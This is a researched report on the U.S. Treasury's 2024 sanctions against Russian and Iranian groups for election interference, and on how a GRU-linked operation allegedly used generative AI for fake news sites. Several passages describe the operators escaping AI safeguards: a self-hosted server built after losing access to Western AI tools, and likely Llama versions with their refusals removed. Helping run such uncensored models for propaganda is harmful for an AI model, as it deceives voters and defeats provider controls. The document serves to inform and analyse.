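# U.S. Treasury sanctions on foreign groups that used generative AI to interfere in the 2024 election

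## What did Treasury do in 2024, and under what law?

On 31 December 2024, the U.S. Treasury Department sanctioned two organisations and one man over interference in that year's presidential election. It was Treasury's third set of election sanctions in four months. The targets were the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow group that Treasury tied to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service; CGE's director, Valery Korovin; and the Cognitive Design Production Center (CDPC), a subsidiary of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Treasury accused CGE of using generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) to produce disinformation quickly.

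### How an OFAC sanction works

Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers U.S. economic sanctions. Its main tool is designation, which means adding a person or organisation to the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). Banks and companies check their customers against this list. Designation is an administrative decision that needs no court approval. OFAC gives the target no warning, since a warned target could move money out of reach.

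Designation blocks all the target's property in the United States or in the hands of a U.S. person, which means the property is frozen but not confiscated. Under OFAC's *Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections Sanctions Regulations* (2019), a U.S. bank that holds a target's money must keep it in an interest-bearing account, and nobody may pay it out without OFAC's permission. U.S. citizens, permanent residents, U.S. companies and anyone in the country may not give the target funds, goods or services, or accept any from it. Foreigners who cause a U.S. person to break this ban also violate it.

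The freeze also covers entities that OFAC has not named if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of them, directly or indirectly. For example, a firm is blocked if one blocked person owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent.

The regulations exempt the import and export of finished information materials, such as publications and films, so an American who only downloads a CGE article would seem to break no sanctions rule. But they prohibit providing services to a blocked group, including helping it write, produce or market its material and leasing it network capacity to transmit data.

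A listed person can ask OFAC for removal. Under OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* to such petitions, the person can argue either that the sanction had no basis when OFAC imposed it or that circumstances have since changed, for instance because the person resigned or the organisation dissolved. On request, OFAC provides a "courtesy document" that lists sources for the unclassified information behind the sanction. Petitioners who fail may try again, though OFAC (2026) expects new arguments or evidence. OFAC now directs all these requests to an online portal, which it opened in June 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*.

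### The election order

OFAC's specific legal authority for sanctioning election interference is Executive Order 13848, which President Trump signed on 12 September 2018. The order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 13848* (2018), declares an emergency over the ability of people outside the United States to interfere in its elections or undermine public confidence in them. It covers break-ins to election and campaign systems and the "covert distribution of propaganda and disinformation". In the order, Trump also acknowledged that there was no evidence of a foreign power ever altering the outcome or vote count of a U.S. election.

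Such an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Biden renewed this one in a notice of 9 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), so the order was in force when Treasury acted later that month and in December.

The order defines foreign interference as a "covert, fraudulent, deceptive, or unlawful" action, or attempted action, by a foreign government or someone acting for one. Its purpose or effect must be to influence the election, alter its result, or undermine confidence in the election or in election processes and institutions. An action is covert if the government behind it apparently intends to keep its role hidden. The definition covers only elections for federal office.

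OFAC does not have to show that anybody changed a vote, or even that many people saw the material, since an attempt with the right purpose is enough. But it does have to connect the conduct to a foreign state. A foreigner who spreads false stories about a candidate for private profit falls outside the definition of interference as written, although the definition opens with the word "includes" and so may cover other conduct. The legal test for a fake news article is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

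Section 2 of the order sets out three grounds for designation:

- the target's own conduct, meaning that it engaged in, sponsored, concealed or was complicit in foreign interference
- material support for the interference or for a person already blocked under the order, which OFAC's regulations read broadly enough to include computers and lodging
- a link to a blocked person, meaning that the target belongs to that person, is under that person's control or has acted on that person's behalf

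The Secretary of the Treasury decides whether a ground for designation applies, after consulting the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Designation also bars the target from entering the United States as an immigrant or visitor.

All three grounds apply only to a "foreign person". In the CGE case, Treasury alleged that the GRU had also paid a network of facilitators based in the United States. If those facilitators are Americans, OFAC cannot list them under Order 13848, but it can enforce the ban on dealings with CGE against them. That ban has applied to every U.S. person since the day of the designation.

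The order also sets up a review after every federal election. Within 45 days of the election's end, the Director of National Intelligence must assess whether a foreign government, or anyone acting for one, tried to interfere, by what methods and through whom. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security then have another 45 days to report whether any interference materially affected election infrastructure, the vote count or the campaigns. After that, Treasury must impose "all appropriate sanctions", and Treasury and State together must advise the president on whether to impose more. They can recommend sanctions on the responsible country's largest companies, including at least one each from finance, defence, energy, technology and transport.

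OFAC does not have to wait for this review before designating anyone, and it made some of the 2024 designations before the election. The December action came 56 days after election day, late enough for an intelligence assessment to have informed it, but Treasury did not mention one in its announcement.

### The Russia order

The second authority is broader. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14024* (2021) declares a separate emergency over harmful foreign activities of the Russian government. Interference in an election, American or foreign, is one of seven such activities in its central list, next to malicious cyber activity, transnational corruption, killings of U.S. or allied nationals and the evasion of sanctions. The order contains no definition of interference and requires no assessment after a vote. It applies to "any person", without the limit to foreigners. (Executive Order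 13694, the 2015 order on malicious cyber activity, gained such a limit only in June 2025, as Jackson (2025) reported in *Trump Guts Biden-Era Cyber Order, Ends Sanctions for Domestic Hackers*.)

Order 14024 is much easier to use against Russians because several of its grounds concern who the target is rather than what the target did. OFAC can list someone for acting on behalf of the Russian government, leading a blocked organisation, working in Russia's technology or defence sector, or being the spouse or adult child of certain blocked persons. None of these grounds requires OFAC to establish that the person interfered in anything.

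### The three actions

| Date in 2024 | Targets | Conduct alleged | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Ten individuals: six from the Russian state broadcaster RT, three from the hacker group RaHDit, and the head of the Russian nonprofit ANO Dialog. Two entities: ANO Dialog and its subsidiary Dialog Regions | Covert recruitment of American influencers; work for Russian intelligence; fake posts and deepfakes; planning of bot accounts to mislead voters | Order 14024 |
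| 27 September | Seven Iranians: Masoud Jalili of the Revolutionary Guards and six employees of the firm Emennet Pasargad | Jalili: hacking a 2024 presidential campaign and leaking the material. The six: a campaign to intimidate voters in 2020 | Order 13848 |
| 31 December | CGE, Valery Korovin and CDPC | CGE and Korovin: disinformation about 2024 candidates, on the GRU's behalf. CDPC: planning influence operations for the Revolutionary Guards | Order 13848 for all three; also Order 14024 for CGE and Korovin; also Order 13694 and section 224 of a 2017 sanctions act for CGE |

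The September action against Russia was part of a wider U.S. response that included internet domain seizures and visa restrictions. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action as Part of a U.S. Government Response* (2024) mainly alleges that RT executives used a front company to recruit American influencers who did not know they were working for RT. RT employee Elena Afanasyeva allegedly dealt with the influencers under a fake persona as an employee of a U.S. company. RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, was the best known of the ten people sanctioned. OFAC did not sanction RT itself that day, but it added RT's parent company, TV-Novosti, nine days later.

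RaHDit presents itself as a group of pro-Kremlin activists, but Treasury described its members as active and former Russian intelligence officers. ANO Dialog is a nonprofit that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. Treasury linked it to deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or images of things that did not happen) and to Doppelgänger, a Russian influence network that came to light in 2022. According to Treasury, ANO Dialog's head, Vladimir Tabak, worked with Russian officials in May 2024 on bot accounts that would spread false information about where Americans could vote.

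That last allegation is election interference on almost any definition, but OFAC did not list Tabak for it, or any of the other eleven for interference of their own. Its stated grounds were that they had acted for the Russian government or, in the case of Dialog Regions, for ANO Dialog. For Tabak, it also cited his leadership of the two organisations. Treasury did not explain why it did not use Order 13848. One effect was that OFAC did not have to match anyone's conduct to that order's definition.

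The action of 27 September did use Order 13848, although only one of its seven targets, Jalili, was connected to the 2024 election. Treasury's statement, which the U.S. Institute of Peace reprinted in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians for Election Interference* (2024), accused Jalili and other members of the Revolutionary Guards of breaking into the accounts of a presidential campaign's officials and advisers, starting in May 2024, and leaking what they stole to journalists and others. The Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Jalili and two other men the same day, according to the law firm Willkie's *United States targets Iranian nationals who attempted to interfere* (2024).

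The other six worked for Emennet Pasargad, an Iranian cybersecurity company. Treasury says that between August and November 2020, the company's staff took or tried to take voter data from state election websites, sent threatening emails to voters and spread false stories about the security of the vote. OFAC had already sanctioned the company in 2019, when it was called Net Peygard Samavat, and again in 2021 for the 2020 operation. OFAC's legal notice (2024) lists all six employees sanctioned in September, but Treasury's December release incorrectly gives the number as five. The wrong figure may come from the 2021 action, in which OFAC listed five associates of the company.

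Treasury listed all seven Iranians for their links to a blocked person, which was the Revolutionary Guards for Jalili and Emennet Pasargad for the other six. Although Jalili was accused of hacking a campaign, Treasury listed him as an agent of the Guards, not for his own interference.

### The grounds against CGE, Korovin and CDPC

CGE is a registered nonprofit foundation established in December 2000. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* (2024) names Aleksandr Dugin, the Russian nationalist philosopher, as its founder, though some coverage of the sanctions has given that role to Korovin, its director. Dugin was already under sanctions in December 2024, because OFAC had listed him in 2015.

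The legal notice, which OFAC (2025) published on 6 January, gives four grounds for listing CGE. The first is section 2(a)(i) of Order 13848, for CGE's own part in foreign interference in a U.S. election. The press release instead uses "foreign malign influence", Treasury's usual phrase for covert or deceptive efforts by a foreign state to sway another country's public or politics. The notice follows the wording of the order, which does not contain that phrase.

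The remaining grounds all concern the GRU, which OFAC had already blocked under several authorities. Each of these also lets OFAC list a group that belongs to the GRU, is under its control or acts on its behalf. OFAC used three of them against CGE: the cyber order 13694, Order 14024, and section 224 of the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA), a 2017 law that requires sanctions over Russian activities that undermine cybersecurity.

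This makes CGE's listing hard to undo. OFAC's guide requires a petitioner to address every authority and ground behind a listing. Even if CGE proved that it had nothing to do with the 2024 election, or a president let the election emergency lapse, CGE would remain blocked as an arm of the GRU.

OFAC designated Korovin under Order 13848 for his own part in the interference, and under Order 14024 for being a leader of CGE. Of the 22 people and organisations it designated in the three actions, only he and CGE were listed for their own election interference.

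Treasury gave one ground for sanctioning CDPC, that it belongs to the Revolutionary Guards or acts for them. This ground also rests on a link to a blocked person under Order 13848. Treasury said that since at least 2023, CDPC had planned operations to stir up social and political tension among American voters before the election. It did not identify any particular operation or say whether CDPC had carried one out.

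## What part did AI play in Treasury's case?

Treasury featured AI prominently in its case against CGE, mentioned it more loosely in its September case against Russia, and left it out of both cases against Iran. None of OFAC's legal grounds in the three actions depended on AI.

### The September announcements

In its 4 September announcement, the U.S. Treasury said as background that Russian state-sponsored actors had long used "a variety of tools", including generative AI deepfakes, to undermine confidence in U.S. elections. It then described RT's covert recruitment of American influencers as "an even more nefarious effort". Treasury did not mention AI in its account of RT or of RaHDit.

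Treasury was more specific about ANO Dialog, the Moscow nonprofit. It said that ANO Dialog uses AI in online disinformation against election campaigns, and that Doppelgänger, the influence network Treasury linked to the nonprofit, had used deepfakes. It also said that in late fall 2023, ANO Dialog's staff picked out American, British and other public figures as potential targets for deepfake projects. Treasury did not name these figures or say whether ANO Dialog made the deepfakes. Its most direct allegation about the 2024 vote was the plan for bot accounts that would mislead Americans about where to vote. As Treasury described it, that plan did not involve AI.

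Treasury was also wrong to write that the EU had sanctioned ANO Dialog "because of" the deepfake planning. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1563* (2023) added ANO Dialog to the EU's sanctions list on 28 July 2023, months before the planning. The Council cited propaganda about occupied Ukrainian territory and links to War on Fakes, a supposed fact-checking project that spread disinformation about the war. It did not mention deepfakes, so the EU listing does not support that part of Treasury's case.

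The 27 September announcement on Iran, which The Iran Primer reprinted, does not mention AI. The hacking methods it describes include spear-phishing (messages tailored to trick a particular person into giving away account access).

### Why coverage tied AI to Iran as well

In December, Treasury described CDPC's conduct in one sentence and did not allege that it used AI. The headline of The Hacker News' *Iranian and Russian Entities Sanctioned for Election Interference Using AI* (2025) and the subheadline of CyberScoop's *US sanctions Russian, Iranian groups for election interference* nevertheless linked AI to both countries, though the articles themselves attributed it only to CGE. Kheiriddin (2025) went further in *AI election interference spurs US sanctions*, writing that both groups were accused of using AI to make deepfake videos, fake news sites and social media posts.

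The likely cause is that Treasury announced the Russian and Iranian sanctions in a single press release, with a heading about AI above the Russian section. The Record's *US sanctions Russian and Iranian entities for interfering in presidential election* treated the two cases separately and noted that Treasury had given fewer details about CDPC. The State Department issued its own statement the same day, reprinted in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Organization for Election Interference*. The department accused both groups of stoking tensions and undermining election institutions but did not mention AI.

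### How CGE's operation allegedly worked

In the U.S. Treasury's account, the operation starts with the GRU. CGE's staff work directly with a GRU unit that oversees sabotage, political interference and cyberwarfare against the West. Since at least 2024, a GRU officer affiliated with CGE had directed Korovin and others at the centre to run influence operations aimed at the U.S. presidential election. (The Hacker News and CyberScoop both called Korovin himself a GRU officer, but Treasury described him as taking orders from one.)

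With the GRU's direction and money, CGE then used generative AI tools to create disinformation quickly. Treasury did not say what form this material took, although its reference to "stories" on imitation news sites suggests mostly written articles. The Associated Press article *Russian and Iranian groups sanctioned over U.S. election disinformation* (Klepper, 2024) reported instead that CGE used AI to make fake videos quickly. Treasury did accuse CGE of directing and paying for deepfakes, but its claim about speed concerned disinformation in general. It also accused CGE of manipulating a video about a vice-presidential candidate "in addition to using generative AI", so it did not claim that AI had produced that video.

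The stories were meant for a network of at least 100 websites that imitated legitimate news outlets. According to Treasury, the network made the stories seem to confirm one another and hid their Russian origin. A reader who doubted a story on one site could find it on several others that looked unrelated. Treasury did not explain how much AI helped. AI presumably helped most with volume, because a hundred sites need a lot of text to look like working newsrooms.

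CGE also built a server to hold both the AI tools and the material they produced. Treasury said foreign web-hosting services would have blocked the activity. It didn't mention AI companies, but the server could have protected CGE from them too. If CGE was running a self-hosted model, meaning one on its own server, no outside company could see what it was generating or cut it off. Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN (2024), had described this weakness in a November alert to banks about deepfake fraud. It wrote that leading AI developers had committed to controls against misuse, but that anyone can modify the code of open-source tools and potentially get around such controls.

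Treasury's wording does not quite establish that CGE had a self-hosted model. A server that "hosts the generative AI tools" could also hold software that sends requests to a commercial model elsewhere, whose provider could still close the account.

The GRU allegedly gave CGE and the facilitators based in the United States money for building and maintaining the server, maintaining the websites and part of the rent on the apartment that housed the server. Korovin played a key role in coordinating the payments. Treasury did not give the amounts, identify the facilitators or say which country the apartment was in. A server that fits in an apartment is small compared with a commercial data centre, so the equipment was probably not a large expense for a military intelligence service.

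### What Treasury did not claim about AI

The only advantage Treasury credited directly to AI was speed. It implied a large volume through the size of the network, but gave no figure for the AI material. The Hacker News wrote that CGE made synthetic content "at scale", but Treasury did not use that phrase. The websites made the stories look corroborated and hid their origin, and would have done the same for stories written by people. Owning the server protected the operation against web hosts. On this account, AI made an existing method of propaganda faster and probably cheaper.

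Treasury did not name any AI model that CGE used. It did not say how many articles AI wrote or what share of the network's output they made up, and it did not quote or identify any of them. The public case is therefore compatible with AI having written anywhere from a small part of the sites' content to nearly all of it.

Treasury also did not say how many Americans saw the material or whether it changed anyone's vote. OFAC did not need such evidence, because Order 13848 covers attempted interference. Without that evidence, the release cannot support any conclusion about how well AI disinformation works on voters.

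### Was the use of AI a legal ground?

In its sanctions tracker update *New Updates for 03-Jan-2025* (2025), the law firm Akin wrote that OFAC had designated CGE and Korovin "due to their use of artificial intelligence tools" to interfere in the election. This reading is understandable because Treasury's press release has AI in a section heading. One way to check it is to remove every sentence about AI from the release and see which of OFAC's grounds still hold.

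The first ground, which OFAC used against both CGE and Korovin, is complicity in foreign interference in a U.S. election. This ground is the hardest to support without the AI allegations, because the main sentence about AI also describes the imitation news sites. Without that sentence, the release still alleges that a GRU officer directed Korovin and other CGE staff to carry out influence operations against the 2024 election, and that Korovin coordinated the GRU's money. Those allegations cover the link to a foreign government and the purpose of influencing the election. The order also requires the conduct to be covert, fraudulent, deceptive or unlawful, and for that the shortened release has only Treasury's general remark that the Kremlin hides behind proxy websites and front organisations.

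But the test doesn't require removing whole sentences. With only the references to AI removed, the sentences still describe a clear deception, in which at least 100 websites pose as independent news outlets while Russian military intelligence pays for them.

The second ground, which Treasury used only against CGE, is the group's link to the GRU. This ground passes even the harsher version of the test, since the release still contains the allegations that CGE's staff work with a GRU unit and take direction from a GRU officer. One of the authorities OFAC cited for this ground is the order on malicious cyber activity, but it did not cite any cyber activity of CGE's own under that order, so the AI server does not appear to be the reason for citing it.

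The third ground is Korovin's leadership of CGE. He is its director, and AI has no bearing on that.

OFAC's formal notice in the Federal Register gives every ground for the December designations without mentioning AI, deepfakes, the server or the websites. Executive Orders 13848 and 14024 do not mention AI either.

The reverse test, which keeps every allegation about AI and removes every allegation about the GRU, gives a very different result. The case would then describe a private Russian foundation that uses AI to fill fake news sites with false stories about American candidates. The first ground would fail on the usual reading of Order 13848, because no foreign government would be involved. The second would fail because OFAC blocked CGE under Order 14024 only for its link to the GRU. The third would then fail too, because Korovin's listing as a leader requires CGE to be blocked under that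 order.

AI could still have mattered as evidence. OFAC does not publish its full file, and records of GRU payments for the server might be among its best proof that CGE works for the GRU. In that case the server would have helped OFAC establish a legal ground because the GRU paid for it, and any other equipment the GRU paid for, such as a printing press, would have served equally well.

### "Foreign malign influence" and the order's definition

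The press release is also a poor guide to the law because its phrase "foreign malign influence" differs in scope from the order's term, "foreign interference". Congress defined "foreign malign influence" in the U.S. Code section titled *Foreign Malign Influence Center*, which set up an intelligence office to analyse such activity. That definition does not govern OFAC's sanctions, and Treasury did not say it was using it, but it shows how broad the phrase can be.

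| | Foreign malign influence (U.S. Code) | Foreign interference (Order 13848) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | The government of Russia, Iran, North Korea, China or another country that the centre's director adds | Any foreign government |
| Means | Any hostile effort, "overt or covert" | Covert, fraudulent, deceptive or unlawful action |
| Target | U.S. policy at any level of government, including elections, or U.S. public opinion | A federal election, or confidence in election processes and institutions |
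| Intent | The objective must be to influence | Either the purpose or the effect is enough |

For example, a Russian state broadcaster might urge Americans, under its own name, to oppose military aid to Ukraine. This could be foreign malign influence under the statute if it counts as hostile. It would not ordinarily be foreign interference under the order, because the broadcaster identifies itself and the subject is a policy rather than an election.

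CGE's alleged conduct fits both definitions, so Treasury's wording didn't affect the outcome. But it could mislead readers into thinking that OFAC can use its election authority against open propaganda in future cases.

### Could the details about the server help anyone?

One practical argument for mentioning AI in the release, which the law did not require, is that OFAC depends on private companies to carry out its sanctions. By describing the server, the websites and the GRU's payments, Treasury told banks, web hosts and AI companies what kind of operation to look for. For instance, a web host might look more closely at a customer who runs dozens of unrelated local news sites, and a bank might check transfers from a Russian foundation to individuals in the United States who pay for servers.

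Treasury did not list any of the 100 or more web addresses, or any technical identifiers for the server. OFAC's notice gives CGE's Russian and English names, Moscow office, founding date, and tax and registration numbers. A bank could use these to recognise CGE as a customer, but not to detect a facilitator who pays the server's bills under another name.

Treasury can be much more specific when it wants companies to detect something. Seven weeks before the December release, Treasury's FinCEN issued an alert on deepfake fraud that gave banks a list of warning signs, such as a customer whose photo does not match their stated age or who uses a third-party webcam plugin during an identity check. The alert also gave banks a search term to include in suspicious activity reports so that FinCEN could find the cases later. The December release has nothing comparable. Treasury may have withheld details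 to protect its intelligence sources, but it did not say so.

If CGE ran its own model, AI companies never handled its requests and had no account to close. A web host or domain registrar would have been better placed to act, since the public could reach CGE's stories only through its websites.

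## What evidence supports the allegations?

Treasury published no evidence with its December announcement, so the public evidence against CGE comes from journalists, researchers and other governments. The most detailed account appeared in October 2024, ten weeks before the sanctions, when Catherine Belton of the Washington Post reported on more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service had shared with the newspaper. Her article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, contains much of what Treasury later alleged. It also identifies a central figure whom Treasury did not name, John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow.

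### What the Washington Post reported

Dougan is a former U.S. Marine and Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia after the FBI searched his home in 2016. By 2024, researchers had linked him to dozens of fake news sites with names such as DC Weekly and Chicago Chronicle. The sites belonged to an influence operation that Microsoft calls Storm-1516 and the cybersecurity company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. (Some researchers use "CopyCop" only for the websites and "Storm-1516" for the wider operation, which also makes fake videos.)

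According to the documents, Dougan's contact at CGE was Korovin, who said in March 2021 that they were "one team". Korovin had written to Russia's Defence Ministry in June 2019 to propose "an internet war against the U.S. on its territory". Both men often met Yury Khoroshenky, a GRU officer who served as CGE's deputy director under the name Khoroshevsky. Khoroshenky sent Korovin instructions for Dougan and other foreign journalists in Moscow, and from April 2022 he paid money into Dougan's Russian bank account.

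Dougan told Korovin that he was using AI to fill DC Weekly with translated Russian news, in a tone critical of NATO and the U.S. government. In spring 2024, his sites began having trouble using Western AI systems, and he had to find a new domain for DC Weekly. He asked Korovin for money to build a powerful server to generate AI content without Western technology. Some of Khoroshenky's payments came after these problems began, and the new server started running that summer.

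The Post's report fits Treasury's account of the server and adds a motive. Treasury mentioned only web hosts that would block the activity, but the Post said the sites were also losing access to AI tools.

The article is limited as evidence because it quotes the documents only in fragments. The intelligence service shared them to show the extent of Russian interference, so it may have chosen the most incriminating ones. The documents use only the name Khoroshevsky. Two European security officials, speaking anonymously, provided his real name and his place in the GRU's Unit 29155.

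Dougan, Korovin and Dugin denied the story, and Khoroshenky did not respond. Dougan said that he did not run sites such as DC Weekly, did not know Korovin or Khoroshenky, and had no connection with the Russian government. "No one sends me money for anything," he told the Post, adding that the documents must be fabricated. Korovin described himself as an academic interested only in ideas and called most of the claims "absurd and ridiculous". Dugin called any suggestion of links to the GRU or of attempts to influence U.S. politics "completely unjustified".

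### What others could confirm

Dougan's claim not to know Korovin is almost certainly false. In *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE*, the open-source research team gnidaproject found a photograph of the two at a Moscow foundation's launch party in 2021. In a recording of a conference that October, Korovin calls Dougan "our photographer". Dougan also filmed a video in an office that several of Dugin's projects share. The agenda for an October 2022 conference lists Dougan, Korovin and Yuri Khoroshevsky, whom it describes as CGE's deputy director.

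The team had doubted that CGE was involved until it read the Post's article. The evidence it then found shows that Dougan and Korovin knew each other well and that CGE had a deputy director by that name, at least on paper, but it does not show payments or orders.

The most thorough official study comes from VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. On 6 May 2025, it published a report on 77 Storm-1516 operations, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025). At least twelve targeted the 2024 U.S. election.

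The agency was confident that Dougan had a role in the websites, which it connected through similarities in how their operators had registered and configured them. It found that he registered at least 84 domains on a single day in May 2024, so Treasury's figure of at least 100 sites is plausible. It also found close links between Dougan, Korovin, Khoroshenky and CGE, but could not confirm that CGE took part directly.

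VIGINUM also could not confirm a direct role for Khoroshenky or Unit 29155, and it calls him only a "potential officer" of that unit. Its main new evidence on him comes from leaked Russian data, which include a Yury Khoroshenky who has the same patronymic as CGE's deputy director and whose listed address is that of the GRU's headquarters.

VIGINUM also found strong ties between Storm-1516 and the propaganda network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Wagner mercenary group. CGE may therefore be one of several organisations behind the operation.

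### How independent are the sources?

Later reports can make the GRU's role look better confirmed than it is. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) states that the GRU pays for Dougan's AI servers, but it cites the Post and Treasury for this. VIGINUM relied on the same two sources for much of what it wrote about the GRU. Recorded Future also owns The Record, which covered the sanctions.

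Treasury's account may not be fully independent of the Post's either. Treasury described the GRU unit that works with CGE in almost exactly the words the Post had used for Unit 29155 two months earlier. Treasury may have drawn on the Post's article, or both may have drawn on the same European intelligence.

Treasury had some details that the Post's article lacks, including the rent for the apartment that housed the server and the payments to facilitators based in the United States. These suggest that it had at least one other source. gnidaproject believes that by "facilitators" Treasury almost certainly meant Dougan. But Dougan lives in Moscow, so either Treasury got his location wrong or it was describing people whom the Post did not mention. Dougan himself is not on the sanctions list. His U.S. citizenship explains why he was not sanctioned under the election order, Order 13848, which covers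 only foreigners.

Stronger evidence of CGE's role emerged in November 2026, when hackers published data from Dougan's devices. In *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*, Hock (2026) reported for the German newsroom CORRECTIV that the data confirm CGE financed Dougan's activity. The data include his messages with Khoroshevsky. In *Johnny on the spot*, Lyndell (2026) used the same data for the Russian investigative outlet The Insider and described Dougan as a Russian disinformation asset.

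The hacked archive appears to come from a different source than the Post's documents. It contradicts Dougan's statement that nobody paid him and supports Treasury's claim that CGE subsidised the operation, although hacked archives can contain planted files. The claim that the GRU supplied the money needs further proof, because a payment from CGE does not by itself show where CGE got its funds.

Another leak from 2026 makes it less clear who was in charge. Delfi Estonia obtained documents from an online platform used by Kremlin officials and the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* uses them to link the company to a false story about Ukraine's president.

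gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* identifies two reports in the leak as the work of the Storm-1516 team. An official in Russia's Presidential Administration, Sofiya Zakharova, had shared them with a contact whom the researchers believe is connected to the GRU. They conclude that the operation at least coordinated with her office and that the GRU's exact role remains unclear. The campaigns in question targeted Armenia and Ukraine, so the leak says little about who directed the work against the 2024 U.S. election.

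### Did the operation run its own AI model?

Treasury's description left open whether CGE's server ran an AI model or only sent requests to a commercial one. Recorded Future found evidence for a self-hosted model. Its strongest evidence is for the more basic claim that the sites used AI, because their operators sometimes forgot to delete the chatbot's remarks. One article from February 2025 began with the chatbot explaining that it would rewrite the text from its existing knowledge. Another, from June 2025, ended with a note that the rewrite was meant to be clear and concise.

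Dougan supplied some of the evidence himself. At a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that no AI models were very good at amplifying Russian news and called for training without Western bias. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on, and he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, the model family that Meta lets anyone download. In June 2025, he told French television that he ran his own models, and the footage showed software for doing so.

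Recorded Future judged it "very likely" that the operators used self-hosted models and "likely" that these were versions of Llama 3 with their built-in refusals removed. The Llama 3 judgement is the weaker one. It relies on Dougan's remark and on a chatbot's answer about its knowledge cutoff, which did not exactly match that of the version Recorded Future considered closest. The company acknowledged that models can be wrong about their cutoffs. It named the two most popular modified versions as candidates without having seen the model on the server.

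This evidence dates from 2025, after the election. It makes Treasury's account more believable, because Dougan evidently had the skills and motive to run such a system. But the claim that the server was working before the vote still depends on the Post's documents and Treasury. Sources also disagree about who ran the sites by 2025. Recorded Future thought Dougan very likely still did. gnidaproject found no clear evidence that he was involved in running them from 2025 onwards, but believed he still helped make content.

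If the model was Llama, the server only partly freed the operation from Western technology. It ran a model made by an American company, though the company could not switch it off.

### The video about a vice-presidential candidate

Treasury also accused CGE of having "manipulated a video" to make baseless accusations about a vice-presidential candidate. GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network* pointed out that Treasury did not say whether this was Tim Walz, the Democrat, or J.D. Vance, the Republican. The Record thought Treasury was probably referring to a video about Walz. In the Post's report on the sanctions, Stein (2024) also pointed to the faked Walz video, but noted that Treasury had not identified the one it meant.

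In the Walz video, which appeared on 16 October 2024, a man claims to be a former student and says Walz sexually assaulted him in 1997. The accusation is false, and the man was impersonating a real former student. The Post found that student, who said he had never met Walz, according to CBS News. Microsoft counted nearly 5 million views of the video on X in less than 24 hours.

U.S. intelligence blamed Russia within a week. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that "Russian influence actors" had created and amplified the material (Axios, *Russia was behind false social posts about Tim Walz*, 2024). The official cited "several indicators of manipulation" (Euronews, 2024) and called "staged direct-to-camera videos" a typical Russian tactic (Michigan Public, 2024).

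Several experts connected the posts to Storm-1516, and Darren Linvill of Clemson University told CBS News that the video resembled the group's work. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online disinformation, saw a link to Dougan. Eleven days before the video appeared, he had used a podcast to present an anonymous man who made a similar false claim about Walz. NewsGuard said only that Dougan's network "may be" behind the video's further spread. Treasury attributed a video it did not name to CGE, but did not explain how it reached that conclusion.

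Nobody has shown that the Walz video was made with AI. Axios called it an AI-generated deepfake, and NewsGuard thought that the speaker was probably AI-generated. Williams (2024), in *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, put the question to two experts, who agreed that the video was fake but not on how someone had made it:

- Andrew Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington thought it was likely a deepfake. He noticed that the upper and lower teeth merged in some frames and that the eyebrows moved at odd moments. He added that the low resolution made it hard to be sure.
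- Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, checked the voice, face and mouth movements with models trained to detect AI. He found minor signs of AI in the audio and none in the face or lips, and thought that a person was more likely impersonating the student.

Treasury's wording leaves it unclear how the video was made. Treasury lists the video separately from CGE's use of generative AI and calls it "manipulated," which could mean a deepfake or ordinary editing, though it is an odd word for a video that just shows an impersonator.

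A better example of AI in the operation's work came in August 2024, when one of its sites published fake recordings in which Barack Obama seemed to imply that Democrats had ordered the attempt on Donald Trump's life that July. The Post called this a deepfake, and VIGINUM's own analysis found that the audio was probably AI-generated. But Obama was not a candidate, so the recordings don't quite fit Treasury's allegation of deepfakes about candidates. Many of the operation's other fakes relied on people. VIGINUM estimated that the operators had recruited amateurs to act or read a script in more than half of the 77 operations.

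### What AI changed at DC Weekly

The best evidence of what AI did for the operation comes from DC Weekly. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's articles from before and after it began to use AI, drawing on 22,889 posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word from other outlets, mainly the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. From that day on, its articles reworded stories published elsewhere but kept their facts, quotations and images. One of the first reworded articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

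(The Post's account seems to put Dougan's boasts about AI in mid-2023, a little before this switch. He may have tried AI on a small scale first, or the Post's chronology may be loose.)

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline because output had slowed in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the effect. The range of subjects also widened. On a standard measure of how many topics an article mixes, the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. AI let the operators use stories from mainstream outlets, which they could not simply copy because the stories lacked the slant they wanted. Leftover text shows the operators also had AI score articles for importance, presumably to choose which ones to publish.

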